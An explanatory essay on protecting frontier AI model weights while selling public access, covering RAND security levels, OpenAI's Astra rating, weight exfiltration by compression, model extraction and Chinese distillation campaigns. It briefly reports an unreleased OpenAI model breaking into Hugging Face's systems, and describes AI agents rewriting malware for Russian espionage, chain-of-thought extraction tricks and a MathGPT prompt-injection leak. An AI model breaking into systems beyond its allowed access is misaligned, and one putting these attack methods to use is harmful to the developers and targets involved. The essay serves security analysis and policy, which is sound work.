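# Public Access to Dangerous-Capability AI Models as Part of Their Security

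## Model weights, served access and capability thresholds

Developers of advanced AI models keep the models' weights secret and sell access to the models. A model's weights are a very large file of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Security experts therefore urge developers to protect the weights, in the most serious cases from foreign intelligence services. The developers also let millions of people send requests to these models over the internet.

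In September 2026 OpenAI applied the two practices to the same model. On September 1 it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the highest on the company's own scale and one no earlier OpenAI model had been given. In tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. Two days later the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced it as the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed". The overview also lists new protections for the model during development, including encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. OpenAI withheld the most advanced hacking abilities from ordinary users at launch, but it still sold the public access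 to much of the capability that was its reason for securing the model.

Whether that makes sense depends on what a copy of the weights gives its holder that a paid account does not.

### What a user receives and what a thief takes

Today's large models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*. The final weights store what the model has learned.

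*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, singles out the weights because they are the product of everything expensive in AI development: computing power, data and research. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the expense of developing an equal model and needs only chips to run the stolen one and its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the thief might infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). These prices are two years old, but the argument rests on the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running it.

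Weights are also a single object, so developers can draw a boundary around them. The know-how behind a model is harder to enclose. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes it as spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and some of it can leak in one short talk.

Users of a served model don't have access to the file containing its weights. They send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API, a channel through which other software can call the model), and the provider runs the model on its own machines and returns the output. The provider can filter out harmful requests before they reach the model and harmful answers before they reach the user. It can also log what each account does, limit how much an account can use the model, close the account, or quickly replace the model. Some providers let customers fine-tune a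 model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, but the altered copy stays on the provider's machines and under the provider's rules.

Stealing the weights removes nearly all of these safeguards. Filters, logs and account bans are separate programs on the provider's servers, so the thief does not copy them with the weights. Refusal training is part of the weights, but the thief can train it away. The provider cannot see the thief's requests, and its later fixes do not reach the stolen copy. RAND describes the result as a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the model. The loss of control is also permanent. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a model among the best of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

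The thief does lack some things that the customer has: the provider's hardware, and the next model.

Three further terms describe ways in which abilities move, or stay put, without a theft:

- *Distillation* is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, teacher. It needs no access to the teacher's weights. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. They add that distillation cannot by itself push past the state of the art, since it needs a teacher, but that it can speed the spread of abilities even from closed models.
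- An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. Once a developer has published them, as RAND points out, guarding any particular copy has no value.
- *Internal deployment* is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, with no outside customers. It closes the public route to the model and leaves the weights to guard.

### The five security levels

The usual scale for how well a developer guards its model weights comes from a RAND study. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each. From this work they defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker a system should be able to stop.

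| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Attacks by organised crime and by insiders | Major criminal groups; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
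| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The few operations to which such a state gives its full resources |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The definitions become more cautious at the higher levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one could only "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system can thwart its own. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach and thought achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at a detailed standard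 for the highest level, appeared in 2026.

The scale measures only protection against theft. RAND's study excluded the misuse of legitimate APIs, although it assumed that most of these models would be online for customers. A developer could in principle reach SL5 and still have a criminal among its paying users.

### Two duties in one policy

Most leading developers now have a written policy that ties precautions to measured abilities. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. These policies commonly use capability thresholds, which require the developer to have certain protections in place if tests show that a model can do something dangerous. The Astra rating comes from OpenAI's policy, so the wording of that policy matters here.

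OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. According to the summary in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

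A model is rated High for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It may do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably defended targets, or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, had this rating.

A model is Critical if, equipped with tools and "without human intervention", it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working method of using a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. A model is also Critical if it can plan "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" and carry them out from start to finish, given only a goal.

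These ratings describe the model rather than the product. OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. A Critical rating is therefore closer to describing what someone who stole the weights would have than what a subscriber gets. OpenAI notes that the published exploit results for Astra likewise come from a configuration for defensive security work, not the default one.

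Once a model reaches High in cybersecurity, two separate duties follow. One is to secure the weights. The framework's list of security controls includes layered defences, encryption, strict limits on which employees have access, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. This duty applies while the model is still in development, whether or not anyone outside will ever use it. The other duty is to safeguard the deployment, and it falls due before release to outsiders. OpenAI can meet it by showing any of three things, alone or together: that users cannot get the harmful ability out of the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable damage, or that the people with access are trustworthy. (Large-scale internal use of a High cyber model brings a further requirement, protection against the model itself acting against its instructions.)

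Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches High only in AI self-improvement requires security controls against theft but no safeguards against misuse by its users. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, also separates the two duties, covering safety mitigations and the protection of weights in different chapters. Its two upper tiers for cyber offence nearly repeat the wording of High and Critical.

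The 2025 framework was unfinished at the Critical level. For all three areas, it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but had not finished doing so when it announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced stronger encryption and protection of the weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in part of the company's training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was by then rewriting the framework.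 The headline refers to another unreleased OpenAI model, which had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

By September 1 OpenAI considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It required the safeguards against misuse to robustly prevent malicious actors from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. For theft, the two September announcements list measures such as isolation and checkpoint encryption but do not specify which class of attacker these should defeat, so an outsider cannot use the announcements to place Astra's weights on RAND's scale.

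### Serving as a means of control

The idea that a developer could control a model by serving it predates these thresholds and was first applied to much weaker models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, so the staging only delayed the spread of the weights. In 2020 it offered GPT-3, the next model, through an API instead. *Structured Access* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane, gave the practice a name and a rationale. It argued that a developer who keeps the system and controls how people interact with it can allow safe uses and block dangerous ones, provided that users cannot get round the limits by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. The paper treated publishing as the alternative to serving, but the developer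 of a model at the Critical level can also choose not to serve the public at all.

### Three adversaries

How much a closed file is worth while the service stays open depends on who wants the model.

A capable state can mount the operations described in SL4 and SL5, and it can also buy accounts through front companies. With the weights, it could use the model for espionage or war without a company monitoring that use. A rival developer wants to build the model's capabilities into its own products. It may get some of them by distilling the model through the service, but the weights would give it all of them and let it retrain the model. A criminal usually wants a result, such as a working exploit or a break-in. Most criminals could not steal well-guarded weights, but if the service's safeguards fail, they can get that result through the service.

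For a model past a dangerous-capability threshold, then, the question is what each of these three could do with the weights that they could not do through the service, and whether running the service makes the weights easier to steal. If the weights would add a great deal, strong protection can be worth paying for even when the service is open to all. If they would add little, the developer gains little from protecting them more strongly unless its security perimeter, the boundary it defends, also covers the right to use the model.

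## How serving the public limits the protection of weights

Running a public service makes a model's weights easier to steal. The safest way to keep a file is to hold a single copy on a machine with no network connection, let almost nothing leave the room, and switch the machine off at the first sign of trouble. A company that sells millions of people access to a model can do none of this with the copies that serve them. RAND noted in its study of weight security that the need to keep models online restricts how far developers can isolate them.

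### Copies, connections and uptime

To serve the public, a developer has to load a copy of the weights onto every group of machines that answers requests. A large service needs a great many chips, so its copies usually sit in several data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies. Because the copies are identical, a thief needs to steal only one. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among its 38 ways of stealing weights. It gives examples from other industries, such as attackers taking Uber's user data from backups that the company kept in a less secure system. From SL3 upward, RAND asks developers to keep weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, on devices that they do not share with other organisations, though cloud companies commonly share devices among customers.

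Guarding one copy of a model better does not protect the copies that serve the public. An intelligence agency may run the model on its own classified network, but a thief can still target whichever copy is easiest to steal.

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but the chips need them in usable form to answer a request. An intruder with enough control of an ordinary server can read them from its memory. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a sealed area that even the machine's operator cannot read. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next strategic step for weight security, and the study includes it at SL4. In mid-2024 RAND judged the technology feasible in the near term but not ready for production.

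The machines that hold the served copies must also accept requests from the internet. RAND considered it infeasible to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. A request passes through several layers of software on its way to the chips, and a flaw in any layer may let an attacker run code on the server. RAND's examples include ShellTorch, an attack on a program for serving models, and LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read what another had left in a graphics chip's memory. Attackers can sometimes exploit the model itself. MathGPT, for example, used GPT-3 to turn questions into computer code, and one attacker worded a question so that the resulting code exposed the application's private settings.

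Customers expect the service to stay up, which slows security work. At SL2, RAND suggests that a company install security updates on personal devices within 7 days, but allows 21 days for production systems. The study also describes how attackers might exploit the pressure to stay up by disrupting a critical service, in the hope that hurried engineers will connect a debugging device to a system that should stay isolated. At SL5 the developer must refuse to connect one, even if a critical production fault goes unrepaired, which would be expensive for a company with paying customers.

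Staff access also exposes the weights, and would do so even if the developer closed its public service. In one respect, it is harder to restrict than public access. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows a public interface that accepts only text and returns only the model's output, but researchers need wider access. Even a seemingly harmless program that reads out one weight at a time can copy them all if it is run enough times. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the developer cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or infeasible.

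### The volume of outgoing data

The size of the weights helps the defender because a file of several terabytes takes time to send over a network, and an unusual flow of data may attract attention. One possible defence is therefore to cap how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. RAND includes hardware-enforced output limits at SL4, but its experts disagreed heatedly about them. Some called the limits incredibly useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate use, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

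How well a cap on total outflow works depends heavily on how many people the model serves. Suppose, using round numbers that describe no real company, that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and that a public service sends out 1 trillion tokens a day at 4 bytes each. The service emits 4 terabytes of text a day, twice the size of the weights. The cap has to let all of that text through to avoid cutting off customers, so it cannot protect the weights. If only the developer's staff used the model and it produced 20 billion tokens a day, it would emit 80 gigabytes daily, and a thief who took over the entire outflow would need 25 days to send out the weights.

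A careful thief would use only a small share of a server's outgoing traffic. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model an attacker who has already broken into a public inference server and hides the weights in the server's normal traffic to users. They assume the defender has the same chance, *p*, of noticing the theft each day. A theft that takes *T* days then succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*, so each extra day lowers the thief's odds.

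The study also found that a thief can shrink the weights far more than a company would for its own use. A company needs its compressed model to run quickly and well, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training, which costs much less than training a model from scratch. The study estimates that a thief could compress the weights by a factor of 16 to 100, enough in its scenarios to cut the time a theft takes from months to days.

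The table applies these ideas to the illustrative numbers, assuming that the thief uses 1% of the outgoing data and the defender has a 1% chance of noticing each day.

| | Public service | Internal use only |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing text per day | 4 terabytes | 80 gigabytes |
| Time to send the full weights | 50 days | almost 7 years |
| Chance of success | about 60% | practically zero |
| Time after 16-fold compression | 3 days | 5 months |
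| Chance of success after compression | about 97% | about 21% |

Compression weakens the cap in both cases, but much of the advantage of low traffic remains. A defender who bases a limit on the full size of the weights will set it too high, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The factor is uncertain for the largest models because Brown and colleagues achieved the 16-fold compression, with little loss of performance, on a model of 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights), tiny by current standards. They suggested that larger models would compress further, based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals.

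A developer with many data centres could cap each one separately. If the public service in the example spread its traffic evenly over 50 sites, each would send out only as much as the internal deployment. That would hinder a thief who had broken into one site, but a thief inside several could take a different part of the weights from each and assemble them later. The developer could also check that outgoing answers are ones the model would really have produced, which leaves less room for hidden data. Brown and colleagues cite 2025 work on such checks that also relies on limits to outgoing data. They preferred a hidden watermark in the weights to the other defences they studied themselves, because it is cheap and reasonably hard to remove. A watermark helps the developer show where a stolen model came from. This might deter a company that wants to sell the model, but it would hardly deter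 an intelligence agency that keeps it secret.

### The exception in the highest level

RAND's SL5 benchmark requires the developer to store weights on a completely isolated network, "except for production use". The copies that serve the public are therefore exempt from the strictest form of isolation. RAND acknowledged this gap and called for more research on how to run production models while meeting SL5. A developer could meet the isolation requirement for an unreleased model but have no established way to protect a released one equally well.

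Even isolated networks sometimes come into contact with the internet. Many classified networks run automated tests for unintended contact, and one expert told RAND that it occurred about 300 times a year. A capable attacker can wait for one of these events, whereas a public service is in contact with the internet as part of its normal operation.

Two of RAND's 38 methods of theft, distillation and model extraction, work through the API itself. In model extraction, an attacker tries to reconstruct the weights themselves from a large number of answers, each of which carries some information about them. Researchers have used ordinary API access to recover the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models. These matrices represent words as lists of numbers and are a small part of a model's weights. Nobody has shown that the method extends to all the weights of a large model. RAND's experts' opinions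 on the feasibility of model extraction ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

If a state queries a model with dangerous abilities in order to copy it, RAND's list counts that as theft. Oddly, the study does not cover a state that asks the same model for a working cyberattack, because RAND left out the misuse of legitimate APIs.

### What developers have promised

RAND counted one leaked frontier model, or arguably two, but its count runs only to mid-2024 and is weak evidence that served models are safe. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

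Developers' own commitments give a better idea of which attackers they expect to stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to tie its precautions to a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under its May 2025 policy, the third level required a model's weights to be "highly protected against non-state attackers". The company activated this level for some of its models that month. It left the higher levels, which might have covered state attackers, largely undefined. Nevertheless, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level.

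Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that approach. Anthropic (2026) explained that some of the protections it had envisaged for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". Anthropic said that defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet would have undermined the policy's intent. Instead, it separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

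Anthropic's own security plans and its recommendations for the whole industry now differ most on protection against states. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets out both for each of several capability thresholds. For AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, it recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", while Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its third level to a wider set of uses. For AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, the recommendation is again roughly SL4. Anthropic's own plan is to complete "moonshot R&D for security", meaning ambitious and possibly unconventional projects to find ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers. This commits the company to doing research, but not to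 reaching any level of protection by a given date.

Anthropic cites competition as the reason, arguing in its policy that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises to delay development and deployment if it has clear evidence that it leads the field with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise, its customers and the public have a firm commitment to protect the weights from criminals, but only an aspiration to protect them from states.

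Serving the public makes SL4 more expensive, because every additional site needs the isolated storage, guards and specialised hardware that SL4 requires. Anthropic did not include this among the reasons it gave in February, and critics of the change can fairly answer that the company chose to serve widely and is partly responsible for the difficulty. The views of the experts whom RAND consulted do not settle whether a company could stop states while serving the public. The optimists think SL3 measures are enough, in which case a company that serves millions can reach the goal. If the pessimists are right, even closing the service would not protect the weights. Public serving makes the most difference if the truth lies between these views, and determined defenders can stop most state operations but only by giving up copies, connections and convenience.

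OpenAI's controls on Astra show similar priorities. When OpenAI rated the model Critical, it named malicious use and unauthorised actions by the model as the two routes to severe cyber harm that it had to cover, but did not include theft of the weights. During its two-week pause, the company strengthened its training systems with isolation, network controls and more monitoring. Another of its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the main purpose was to keep models in, though the same barriers can also hinder a thief trying to take weights out. However, these measures, like the encryption of checkpoints, are for the model in development. The public release also created running copies, which have to be in usable form whenever they answer a request.

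### Whether better protection is affordable

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks developers can protect their systems much better without giving up their products. His *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* argues against people who believe that protecting AI systems from states is impossible or would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts much of their case. He writes that companies are only months ahead of their closest competitors, so a security measure that slowed one of them by half would be untenable. He also expects that protecting a large share of research secrets would cost too much.

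Weights are different because they are large and almost nobody needs to handle them. Nearly all uses of a model, including most research inside the company, require only its output. Brundage therefore compares a well-designed data centre to a deep vault with a few well-understood openings. Several people would have to approve any transfer of weights out of it. Software and hardware at both ends of each cable would let through only certain kinds of data, up to a daily limit, and anything unusual would prompt a careful review. The goal is to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it.

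His evidence that security can coexist with mass use comes from cryptography. Billions of people rely on a small number of private keys used to certify the identity of websites, and the owners of those keys routinely protect them from theft. The comparison is weaker for a served model, because the owner of such a key can keep it offline and use it rarely, whereas a popular model runs all day on thousands of chips. The daily volume limit in his design would also do little to protect a service as large as the one in the illustration, which sends out more data every day than its weights contain. Such a service would have to rely mostly on the restriction on what kind of data may leave.

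Brundage's argument about cost is more persuasive. A company that develops strong protections on its own bears the whole expense, while other companies and the public share the benefit. He proposes that governments and philanthropists pay for research, and that developers share tested designs for secure APIs. He also concedes that confidential computing, which many experts consider a key part of any solution, could not yet handle production-size models when he wrote.

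The most ambitious proposals would put the weights inside hardware that can use them without revealing them. Banks and certificate authorities already protect cryptographic keys this way, using *hardware security modules*, tamper-resistant devices that sign or decrypt data without releasing the key. RAND recommended that industry develop similar devices for AI. Such a device would run the model inside its sealed hardware and return the answer to each request, but it would have no command for reading out the weights. An intruder who took over the surrounding server could then do little more than a customer can. The number of copies would also matter much less, because each would be sealed in its own device.

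Nobody has yet shown such a device serving a frontier model to the public. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society what the field should work on. Confidential computing for key components came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, both as work still to do. A large model is harder to protect than a cryptographic key because it occupies many chips instead of one, so designers would also have to protect the connections between them. Determined states can also open sealed hardware that they obtain. RAND describes attackers who drill into chips, freeze memory or disturb the power supply until a device malfunctions. Sealed hardware would therefore still need guards, though a thief would have to reach the machine in person instead of breaking in remotely.

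If the engineering succeeds, a developer could serve a model widely with much less risk to its weights. But the device would still have to answer every customer, and a state with an account could keep asking for exploits or collecting outputs to train its own model.

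## What a state can obtain through the service alone

Without stealing a model's weights, a state can use the model to help with espionage or weapons research, or use models that the state's own companies have distilled from it. Most of the public evidence of both comes from Anthropic, which sees the traffic to its Claude models but also competes with several of the developers it has accused of distillation.

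### Direct use

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but a determined user there can get it through resellers, often called transfer stations, which pass on requests from people who cannot register themselves. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), these resellers create thousands of accounts with invented identities and fake or stolen credit cards. They also use stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, so that their requests appear to come from that customer.

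Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an ordinary criminal case in which hackers used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. It also describes a state operation in much more detail. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-20006 and considers its methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. Public reports link the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

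GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. It used AI at every stage. AI agents drew up lists of targets, registered web domains for deceptive emails, ran commands on victims' computers and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. If a security product detected one of the group's tools, the agents rewrote and retested it until nothing detected it. The human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and spent several days reverse-engineering a drone's vision system, recovering its parts list and suppliers. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

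Russian intelligence could hack its targets long before it had Claude, but the service gave it more labour. Anthropic judged that campaigns of this kind would have needed many skilled operators even a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that Chinese military researchers also used Claude to code 16 tools, aimed at Taiwan, for suppressing air defences, and to draft specifications for torpedo defences.

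The provider's safeguards limit what a state can get this way. A filter can recognise a request for a working exploit, but it has more trouble with a request to register a domain, set up a mail server or sort a folder of documents, because honest customers ask for the same things every day. Anthropic argues that commentators worry too much about exploits and too little about the rest of an attack, where AI lets hackers work faster and attack more targets with fewer people.

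All the cyber operations in Anthropic's account involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking with its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. This is weak evidence that a provider can serve a very capable model and still keep spies from using it to hack, because Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed, and a state's best operators are the most likely to escape notice. The operations with the older models also show that a state can do serious damage with a model well short of the most dangerous one on sale.

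Exposure harms a state more than it harms most criminals. The provider can read what the accounts send. Anthropic passed what it learned to the authorities, then published the alias of one of the Russian operators, the names of the group's malware and the kinds of organisation the group had targeted. If the group had run stolen weights on its own computers, it would have revealed none of this to the provider.

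Whatever a state types into the service reaches a foreign company. In September Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi, had fed their own users' conversations into Claude to collect its responses. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information from large multinational companies and from people connected with states. A military that planned operations with a rival country's model would knowingly risk exposing its plans in the same way, and the provider could cut it off at the start of a war. Direct use therefore suits work where a state can accept being discovered or interrupted. Much espionage is work of this kind. For example, GTG-20006 kept what it had stolen after Anthropic shut down the group's accounts.

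### How distillation works

Distillation lets a state, or a company within its reach, train a model that it keeps after its accounts are closed. The developer of this "student" model sends the "teacher" model a large set of questions, stores the answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student to imitate the rest. A former engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba told Reuters that the method is attractive because one expensive query can be used repeatedly. The Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents.

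One of those papers, from November 2024, shows how small such a project can be. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used a cheaper OpenAI model to translate them. They then used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They also warned that developers who relied too heavily on distillation would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

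More ambitious distillers want the teacher's *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer. This reasoning shows the student how to solve a hard mathematics problem, which it would otherwise have to work out from the answer alone, so providers usually hide most of it. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes ways around this restriction. A distiller can instruct the teacher to explain each step, or give it a flawed chain of reasoning and ask for corrections. A distiller can also have the teacher grade other models' answers and explain the grades, which reveals the teacher's standards for good work.

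The student's final ability depends partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and how much computing power it has for training. It also depends on how capable the student is to begin with, because a strong model can learn from examples that a weak one cannot use.

### The campaigns disclosed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) describes the best-documented campaigns. The company said that three Chinese developers had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions.

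| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on many kinds of task; grading of answers; inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; using and coordinating tools |

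DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but it shows several ways to use a teacher model. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced chains of thought for training. It also had Claude score answers against a list of criteria. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and receives a score for each attempt, so Claude was in effect grading DeepSeek's model. Finally, DeepSeek asked how to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders in ways that would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these answers to train its models to steer conversations away from forbidden subjects.

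Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts of different types, which made them harder to link. Later it focused on extracting and reconstructing Claude's reasoning.

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign in progress, before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Each public release therefore gave the distiller a better model to learn from almost immediately, while a thief who had stolen the previous model's weights would have had to break in again.

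The developers bought access from resellers that ran what Anthropic calls "hydra clusters", large networks of fraudulent accounts spread across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned one account, the reseller replaced it with another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic said it traced the campaigns to the three companies "with high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms that saw the same activity. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans.

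These numbers are large for a customer but small for a provider. If each exchange returned 2,000 tokens, a figure assumed only for illustration, the 16 million exchanges would have produced 32 billion tokens. That is about 3% of one day's traffic for the illustrative service that sends out 1 trillion tokens a day, and the real campaigns were spread over a longer period. At 4 bytes a token, this output would come to 128 gigabytes, a sixteenth of the size of the weights in the same illustration. It would not trigger a cap on outgoing data, one of the main defences against weight theft. The distiller also doesn't need to hide anything in the traffic, because the answers are what the service is supposed to send.

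The exchanges average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed, so the provider has to notice that many accounts are doing the same thing. Anthropic looks for near-identical prompts that target one narrow ability and arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It has built automated detectors for such patterns and shares its findings with other developers and cloud companies. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that every technique in its brief also has harmless uses, so a provider that blocks too readily will lose honest customers.

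### The accusations widen

The campaigns continued after they became public. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September its count for Alibaba had reached 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the February total for all three developers, though some of the increase may reflect better detection. A news story from the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reports that the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. At 2,000 tokens an exchange, the three months of traffic would make up about 0.3% of what the illustrative service sent out in that time.

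Anthropic now names seven Chinese developers. Some of their newer methods are much harder to detect than mass questioning. Resellers save their customers' conversations with American models, without the customers' knowledge, and sell the transcripts to developers. Real people asked these questions for their own purposes, so the provider has no unusual pattern to find. Some developers also secretly sent their own users' requests to Claude and kept the replies for training.

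On September 8, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money, switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one, and checked the quality of the answers in case the provider was tampering with them. The agencies recommend that providers do this to suspected distillers, subtly altering responses so that the data are less useful.

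The agencies also said that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. If so, even the added safeguards on Anthropic's most powerful models did not stop a rival from using one of them to train its own. However, the advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025. This mistake makes the advisory a poor guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one, but it does not undermine the general accusation, which agrees with the companies' own reports.

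China rejected the accusation the next day. The foreign ministry called it unfounded and attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). A commerce ministry spokesperson instead described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

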